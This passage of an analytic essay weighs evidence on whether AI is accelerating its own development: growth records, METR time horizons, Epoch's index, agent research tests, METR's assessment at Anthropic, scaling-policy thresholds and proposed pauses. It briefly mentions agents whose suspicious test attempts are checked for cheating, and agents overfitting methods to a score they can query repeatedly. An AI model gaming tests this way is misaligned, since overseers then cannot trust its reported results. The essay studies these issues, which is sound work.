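Kurzweil answers that new S-curves start where old ones end. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, agrees, but says that periods of slow growth separate the curves. The price of computing counts against this, because it fell throughout the twentieth century despite several changes of technology. Modis has a stronger case with other technologies. Roodman, for example, points out that aviation made far less progress in the half-century after the first Moon landing and the Boeing 747 than in the half-century before. Aviation is also the kind of specific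 example that a commenter in *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* wanted from people who accuse Kurzweil of picking his examples.

Two decades after his first forecast, Modis checked the two curves in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. An exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. His S-curve put the next one around 2033. But this test also depends on who chooses the milestones. A supporter of Kurzweil could count the smartphone and the first large language models as milestones, and no agreed rule would exclude them.

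Ord's reply to the S-curve objection is more useful. He accepts that growth will level off, but argues that a faster-than-exponential curve could still describe AI well until it nears its ceiling, which could be many times higher than today's level. His argument allows for an explosion but gives no evidence that one will happen. Kurzweil's law adds little to the case because it combines many different trends under one name, a criticism made in TechTalks' *Is it time to retire futurism?* (2022).

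### Did the information age speed up growth?

If the information age were a stage like farming or industry, it should appear in the growth records. The table shows the world's average yearly growth. The figures up to 1998 are Maddison's, and the last row combines Roodman's output figures with United Nations population estimates.

| Period | World output | Output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1820 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
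| 1820–1870 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| 1973–1998 | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 2.5% |

World economic growth rose clearly with industrialization but not with computing. It was fastest between 1950 and 1973, before most offices had a computer, and has been lower since. It recovered after 2000 largely because China, India and other poorer countries were catching up, often by building factories. In the United States, which led the development of computing, output per person grew by about 2.5% a year from 1950 to 1973, 2% from 1973 to 2000 and 1.2% from 2000 to 2019. Hanson examined Maddison's world figures for 1950 to 2003 and found that no particular technology had left much of a "fingerprint" on them.

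It could still be too early to tell whether a new growth mode has begun. Farming began about five thousand years before it dominated Hanson's series, and world growth did not reach 2% until about a century after James Watt's steam engine. A new mode may also start as a small sector that grows much faster than the economy around it. Hanson noticed that the number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years in the eighteenth century, when world output took about a century to double. Computer hardware has doubled every one to two years for decades.

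But Hanson also warned that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. Computing has so far followed this pattern. Farming and industry each eventually made output grow tens or hundreds of times faster, while computers have not doubled the growth rate in half a century.

Judged by growth, the information age is a late phase of industrial society, even though it changed what most people do at work. This weakens the common argument that a singularity is due because the intervals between farming, industry and information seem to have shortened, from thousands of years to about two hundred. If the information age is not a separate stage, only the transitions to farming and to industry remain, and the single interval between them cannot show that intervals are getting shorter.

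## Tests of AI systems on research tasks

AI could restart Kremer's loop of people and ideas only if it can do the work of researchers, and tests can measure this more directly than growth records can. A controlled test gives AI systems, or AI systems and people, the same task under the same conditions and scores them by the same rule, so that differences in score reflect ability rather than easier work or a more skilful user.

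Such a test covers only part of the feedback loop. Its designers have already chosen a question worth asking, cut it down to a few hours or days and decided what counts as an answer, steps that are part of the research in a laboratory. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of differences between its test tasks and real work. In the test tasks, a computer can score every answer, agents don't have to deal with other agents, resources are seldom scarce, and a single mistake rarely ruins the whole task.

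### METR's time horizon

The most widely discussed measure is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
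2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR scores the attempts automatically, and human reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The curve has the form

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*s*

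where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *s* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives horizons of 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%, which makes *s* about 0.5. If the curve continued unchanged, the model would reach 95% only on tasks of about three minutes. METR would need many more short tasks to check this.

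Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a measure based on a 50% success rate does not address reliability at all. For research, that rate may be enough when failures are obvious and retrying is easy. But METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so retrying could help only with the rest.

METR's human testers knew as little about each task as a new hire would. An employee familiar with the project would be quicker, so an AI system with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily replace that employee for 12 hours.

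The next table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The first four figures are from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last is METR's lower bound.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

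The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, had reported a doubling every seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up in 2024.

Some of the apparent acceleration came from a change in the test. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR (2026) noted that the new doubling time was within the margin of error of the old one.

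In an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. METR compared several curves for models released up to March 2025, and an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one. Todd reports that many people expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct itself over several weeks should also manage several months. One of his readers made a good objection, at least about people, that handling multi-week tasks well does not make a junior programmer able to lead a project for years.

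The shape of the curve also depends on treating every doubling of the time horizon as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without this assumption. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes were hardly easier than tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

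### Beyond sixteen hours

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on which it fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so the margin of error around its 12 hours runs from 5 to 66. In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the organisation described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and since May it has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. (The longest single task takes about 30 hours, according to Todd, but a few tasks of that length cannot fix the position of a curve.)

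Near the limit, small decisions in the analysis matter more. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, and some values dropped by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of errors in the times humans took on the tasks, which METR had treated as exact. These errors could plausibly move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, even the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave its better testers the harder tasks, and the published data don't show whether it did.

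METR published a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. An increase from 12 hours in February to 40 in September would be a doubling every four months, so the trend seems to have neither sped up nor slowed down. However, that comparison mixes two sets of tasks, and the figure for Astra is third-hand.

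### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the strength of the loop, covers more than software. At the time of Todd's article, it combined 37 benchmarks into one number. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, much as one could rank pupils who sat different but overlapping exams. The scale is set so that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. Harder benchmarks still separate models that have reached the top of easier ones, so the index can distinguish between models for longer than a single test can.

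Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimated that AI capabilities have grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months, which agrees with METR. But the rule was derived from models that METR had already measured, so some agreement is to be expected.

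The index and the choice of benchmarks can affect whether a new model appears to speed up progress. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates placed it roughly on Epoch's existing trend. Todd thought Anthropic had most likely been behind and was catching up, or had used an unusually large amount of computing power for this model.

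Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more general problem. Nobody has a scale of AI ability on which every point is an equal improvement, in the way that a degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the thermometer. Chalmers had the same difficulty with intelligence. The index can therefore show that one model is better than another, but a straight or upward-curving line on it is, by itself, weak evidence for or against an explosion. Finding out how much a point matters requires measuring its effect on research, as Cunningham and colleagues tried to do.

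### Research with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

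The task stayed the same, so this is strong evidence of how the models compare. The figure of 52 is much less informative about AI progress as a whole. Anthropic warns that it depends on how much the original code can be improved, and cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Engineers have already worked hard on the code that trains large models, so savings of this kind may bring only one of the "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

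CORE-Bench, another test of well-defined work, requires a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. The success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing results is necessary for much research, but CORE-Bench doesn't test whether a model can come up with research ideas.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a more ambitious experiment, in which AI agents did alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share it recovered of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. For example, if the weak model scored 60% and the strong model 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap and score 50%.

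Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. AI agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

The agents had several times as many working hours as the two people, which may explain part of the difference. The extra hours hardly matter to a laboratory, since $18,000 is cheap and the agents can work in parallel. It is more serious that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and that the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Agents that can check their score hundreds of times can also fit their method too closely to it, so their success may be partly specific to the test.

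### Choosing what to do next

Anthropic also tried to test judgement. It searched records of its researchers' work with Claude from early 2026 for moments when a person had taken a detour, and found 129. It showed various models only what had happened up to each moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of the comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

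These were all moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If those two rates held generally, the researcher would have to go wrong in more than two-thirds of all decisions for the AI's advice to win most of the time. The improvement between models is more interesting than the win rates themselves, although the judge was a Claude model and might prefer suggestions that resemble its own.

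In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to a whole project. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

Two cases are a very small sample, and authors may judge a rival attempt at their own question harshly, though they know better than almost anyone what a good answer would look like. The agents had a good question and working code and still did not produce acceptable research, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that engineering was the main obstacle.

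METR's November tests included similar tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and in another, they had to grade philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful and that the models graded the arguments worse than people did. Designing a useful test is close to what AI researchers do when they decide what to study, so the first result is directly relevant to the feedback loop.

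### Programmers with and without AI

Other experiments measure how much AI speeds up people. From February to June 2025, METR had experienced open-source programmers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The result drew attention because many programmers believed AI made them faster, but it describes the tools of that period, before most programmers used agents that could write and run code on their own.

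METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

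Both new results are compatible with no effect, and METR does not trust either as a measure of the true speed-up. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

Suppose a programmer's tasks are all the same length, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half. The average saving is 35%. If the programmer submits only the tasks on which AI saves 10%, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

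METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some programmers ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, and by more than the raw figures indicated, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. The method worked when AI was optional for most programmers, but became harder to use as AI became more useful.

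### Where answers are hard to check

The largest gains in these tests came on tasks with a clear score, such as the speed of a program. Results were much weaker when people had to judge the quality of the work. METR also found that agents score substantially lower when people assess the whole result than when the check is automatic.

One cause is how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task many times and learns from its successes. This works best when a computer can immediately check whether the model succeeded. Nobody can score a new research direction that quickly, because its value may not be clear for years. Good tests also need quick and reliable scoring, so they tend to measure the kind of work that developers can train AI to do.

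Anthropic answers that judgement may be another ability that AI acquires later, as happened with explaining jokes. The results of its test of next steps are consistent with this possibility, but the increase from 51% to 64%, on a selected set of human mistakes, is small compared with the increase from 3 to 52 on training code.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, in real laboratory work, the company's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they succeeded on 69% of communication tasks between August and October 2026. Ease of checking cannot fully explain these results, because code is easier to check than a memo. A large existing codebase contains many dependencies that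 a self-contained test leaves out, and people may also accept a mediocre memo more readily than a faulty program.

OpenAI's figures also allow a rough comparison with METR's. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two success rates, with the midpoint of each range as the task length, gives the horizons in this table.

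| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| At 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon is far below the working week that Faisal reports for METR's new tasks, but it doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as METR's. The 80% horizon hardly changed. These estimates are uncertain because the curve is fitted to only two success rates per month, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of task lengths measured. However, Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI after adjusting its data for unclear requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. He finds that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are more than thirty times higher. METR had expected some gap because people who know a project work faster than METR's testers, but Naam estimates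 that this accounts for at most a tenfold difference.

Unreliable help also creates the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad described, because people have to check it. Anthropic argues that setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work, so AI could greatly speed up research even without good judgement. If people kept 5% of the work, research could become at most twenty times faster, but the limit would fall to four times if checking the agents' output raised their share to 25%. Anthropic reports that code review has already become a bottleneck.

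## What has been observed in laboratories and the economy

High scores on research tests do not prove that AI speeds up AI development, since a company may use a capable system badly or lose the time it saves waiting for chips. It is more direct to measure how fast a company's models improve and then look inside the company for the cause. METR did this at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that progress there had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Effects of that size are much harder to find in the wider economy.

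### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw data that AI companies normally keep secret, such as test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, and spending on running AI agents. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models for much of the analysis.

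METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It had reasons to expect a smaller speed-up, since ideas get harder to find and progress also depends on computing power. A large speed-up would therefore probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast.

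Most of the published evidence comes from one graph of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The result depends partly on models that the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card (the technical description) for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement)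 notes that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's report.

The speed-up fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's models may have been behind and caught up, or they may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. If Anthropic was catching up, its recent pace is a poor guide to its future pace, because the gains from catching up end once it draws level.

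Toby Ord reached a similar number using a different method. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Ord argues Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord gets a speed-up of about 1.4.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
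| Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, from AECI scores with unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Ord, allowing for a one-off jump | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

METR is confident that the growth of training compute did not speed up. Ord could still be right, because a year of scores includes few models, and one unusually large training run can change the slope of such a short trend even if training compute grows steadily over several years.

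The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR agrees that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This is a fair defence of METR, but outsiders cannot check it. Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of the feedback loop appeared earlier, provided a partial check by testing the result against public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

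Even a perfectly measured slope would apply only to the kind of work in the index, mostly tasks whose answers are easy to verify. METR lists this among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. It also says the index has sometimes understated what a new model could do in practice. For example, according to Rodriguez, growth in mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

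### How much of the speed-up AI caused

AI progress has accelerated before without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated, and Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which use a human-invented technique of working through a problem in steps before answering. A steeper trend at Anthropic could likewise come from a good idea, a new source of data or a wave of hiring.

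METR nevertheless guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. As Rodriguez describes the reasoning, a breakthrough or a hiring spree could have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the detailed argument, so the 80% figure is harder to check than any other number in the report.

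Rodriguez cites the timing as support, since the line turned upwards at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. This support is weak because METR itself believes that causes other than AI mattered a great deal in those months.

Records of who does the work are more useful. Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although they saw early signs of Claude contributing on its own. One researcher said that good directions had emerged because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". When tests take little time and compute, an assistant that tries ten mediocre ideas can replace some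 of the judgement needed to pick the best one in advance, but this does not apply to ideas that need a large training run.

The amount of code has grown even faster. Between April and June 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each new line were as good as an old one, coding agents alone would more than double a researcher's effective output under all his models. He presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues reject it. The assumption about quality is a large one, because AI tends to write more code than a person would for the same job.

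Employees give much higher figures. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the best unreleased model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's overall gain.

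METR had made the same complaint when surveys suggested the opposite. It criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing in a May review of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusions, which covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic's argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it. By November, METR thought this was happening.

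### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her calculation goes through three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to more than double their pace to double the total, perhaps to 2.5 or 3 times the old one. (If each source supplied half of the earlier progress, for example, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast.)
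2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra takes a range of 2 to 3, which gives 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the gain has to keep growing merely to hold the new pace. After several months, it may have to be about tenfold.

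A tenfold gain here means that each researcher does ten days' work in one day. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way.

Cotra notes that her result agrees well with the twelvefold gain in the staff polls. But the agreement supports METR's finding only if both numbers are sound, and she calls her own very uncertain. The second step assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu could not tell from their data whether that is true. If extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra experiments, even a hundredfold gain would not double the pace, and the acceleration would need another explanation.

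### Anthropic's own threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a rule in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic had committed in advance to treating two years of ordinary progress in a single year as a warning. This doubling is measured against both the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much and the pace expected without AI. Automation must also be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

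In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of its report, however, the company wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it considered its central estimate, just below two, more likely too high than too low (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

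METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July carried little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either number, and a sharp threshold will produce such disputes whenever the measurement is poor.

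Anthropic then changed its position within weeks, in documents it had to file before selling shares to the public. In the 26 October version, it warned that it might notice an acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold.

Anthropic based that declaration on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. It also said the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers, which is the other way to meet the threshold under the policy.

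A forecast is a weaker basis than a measurement, but it is reasonable to allow one because test scores arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for a clear trend will take its precautions late. However, outsiders cannot judge the forecast. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the account could be commercially sensitive even if it did not help other companies go faster.

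### Does a doubled pace sustain itself?

Nobody has observed a self-sustaining acceleration at Anthropic, because its staff, computing power and other outside inputs have all been growing. A doubled pace does not imply that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

Suppose outside inputs alone would produce a pace of 1, and the feedback loop adds half of the current pace. The pace then settles at 2, where it equals 1 plus half of itself. A loop with a strength of 0.5 can therefore double the pace and hold it there, but it still depends on outside inputs. In general, the pace settles at 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the strength of the loop.

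| Strength of the loop | Pace at which progress settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

If AI caused 80% of the extra pace at Anthropic, it made work there 1.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.45. METR's whole range, from 1.3 to 3 times, is consistent with loops too weak to sustain themselves. So is the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues of 9% per point of capability, against a threshold of 15%. That is a strength of 0.6, which would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast.

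However, these are the values at which the pace would settle, and a much stronger loop would also pass through 2 as the pace rose. A single year of faster progress cannot distinguish a pace that has settled at 2 from one that is still rising. The loop's strength also changes as AI takes over more kinds of work. If engineers had gained tenfold instead of fourfold over the 16 points that Cunningham and colleagues studied, the figure would be about 14% per point, almost at the threshold. But the staff who reported gains of that size were using stronger models, so their gain was spread over more points and was smaller per point.

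The pace of progress from here will be better evidence of which kind of loop is operating. If the loop is weak, the pace should level off at some multiple of the old one, but if it is self-sustaining, the multiple should keep rising, so that what used to be two years of progress takes one year, then six months, then three months. METR saw some signs that growth rates had recently risen further. It also found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the following twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks, and it has little confidence in its latest view.

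### Slowing down on purpose

People can also weaken the loop deliberately. In September 2026, while METR was still working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, according to The Indian Express, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that the company could better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic was also holding back the general release of some newer models until it had better filters against misuse. At twice the old pace, six weeks brings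 about as much progress as three months did before.

Amodei announced a second measure that acts on the loop directly. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. He wants Congress to require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. Such a wait sets a minimum generation time, which by Ord's theorem rules out infinite growth in finite time. Its practical effect depends on how often new models appear. Anthropic's last three internal models finished training within about three months, so with a 90-day wait, the company would often have a newer model ready before it could use the previous one for this research.

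Tech Trenches is unimpressed by Anthropic's reported delay of a training run, mainly because nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can confirm the new one. The 14-day rule exempts safety and security research, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. The article concedes that a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, and the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The start of the training run probably did move, but the products that earned money kept to their schedule.

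But the same prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. A company that loses ground by pausing alone has good reason to keep its pauses short, so Amodei proposes making every laboratory wait.

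AI companies would need a common measure of progress to pause together. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining, and thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI asked other companies to do the same so the industry could use the figures to pace development. The figures would show progress in pretraining, but much recent improvement comes from later stages of training, which they don't cover.

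### Revenue, adoption and jobs

Outside the laboratories, the fastest growth is in the revenue of AI companies. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. This growth appears to be faster than exponential, which would strengthen the economic loop.

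But combining companies that grow at different steady rates can produce the same pattern. By Todd's figures, OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 80 and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another starts with 20 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third, although neither company has accelerated. Combined growth can approach tenfold a year this way but cannot exceed it. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep its rate once it makes up most of the total.

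Other firms have taken up AI more slowly. The US Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to just under 10% in August 2025. The share nearly doubled at once when the Bureau later widened the question to include any business function, so combining the two series would exaggerate the growth in AI use.

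In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business, but only 39% reported any effect on profit, and most of those put it below 5%. Large firms are overrepresented in the survey, which explains part of the gap between its 88% and the Census figures.

At software companies, slower code review offsets some of the gain from AI. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, reported in 2025 that developers in teams with heavy AI use completed 98% more code changes, while review time per change rose by 91%. It found no clear link between AI use and company-wide performance. Faros AI has a commercial interest in the subject, but its data match Anthropic's experience of code review as a bottleneck and what the weak-link models predict when only one task in a chain gets faster.

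AI may have begun to reduce employment among the youngest workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to track employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations, employment had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, while employment among older workers in the same jobs held steady. The gap was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to take over tasks.

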